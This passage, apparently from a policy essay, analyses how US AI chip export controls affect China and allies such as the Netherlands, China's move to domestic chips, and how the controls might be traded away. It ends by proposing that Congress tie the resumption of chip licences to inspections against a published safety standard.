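**The controls may harden the rivalry.** In September, Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quoted the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describing Amodei's plan as an attempt to shut China out of global AI governance. The newspaper had an obvious motive, but Amodei does propose both a slowdown and tighter restrictions on China in the same essay, and a reader in Beijing is bound to connect them. Still, the controls did not stop the two governments from agreeing on a regular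 AI dialogue later that month, though they may be one reason the talks cover so little.

The damage among allies may be worse, because a safety regime can begin without Beijing but needs the suppliers from the start. Belfield's first phase needs the Netherlands to share data willingly, and the MATCH Act has already angered the Dutch government.

The controls may speed up China's move to domestic chips. China has been trying to replace foreign chips since long before 2022, and the controls gave it another reason. Beijing kept pushing buyers toward domestic processors even after Washington agreed to sell the H200, which suggests that relaxing the controls would not end the effort. But the best Chinese developers still seem to want American hardware, although critics of the controls would expect Chinese buyers to have switched by now. According to IFP, the White House has asserted that Moonshot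 AI trained Kimi K3, the leading Chinese model, on Nvidia GB300s that it rented in Thailand. If so, substitution is proceeding slowly, and the suppliers can still offer hardware that Chinese developers want.

**Governments may trade the controls away before turning them into a safety regime.** Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* reported that the Commerce Department lifted its controls on selling chip design software to China in July 2025. At the time, the department was reportedly drafting new limits on AI chips for Malaysia and Thailand. Trump attached no safety requirement to the H200 sales he allowed that December. In November 2026, BIS abolished the validated end user scheme, whose security and reporting rules had been the closest thing to safeguards in US export law.

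By IFP's figures, the American advantage over China is 50- to 100-fold in making AI computing power but only about tenfold in access to it. China therefore has five to ten times as much computing power as it would have from its own factories alone. IFP attributes this to approved sales, smuggling, cloud rental and a failure to stop foreign chip factories from serving Chinese front companies. Washington could have prevented much of this, so the suppliers have lost more of their advantage through their own policies than through Chinese progress in chipmaking.

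Belfield wrote in 2024 that the controls had enough bipartisan support to last for the foreseeable future. That is still mostly true of Congress, but not of the White House. The president would also have to want the option. After Amodei's essay, Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto.

The AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, now attached to the defence bill, would make the chip controls harder to trade away. This addresses the worry that a president will give them up for commercial gains such as soybean sales. But the bills would also stop a president from using the controls as leverage to obtain inspections, because the president couldn't offer chips in return.

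Congress could solve this by writing the exchange into the law. A clause could let the department resume licences for any country once agreed inspectors had confirmed that it met a published safety standard. The reported terms of the bills include no such clause. The United States would give up little by adding one now, because neither the inspectors nor the standard exists. The Dutch would have a better reason to cooperate than the threat of American jurisdiction over ASML, and Beijing would know for the first time what it had to do to get the chips.
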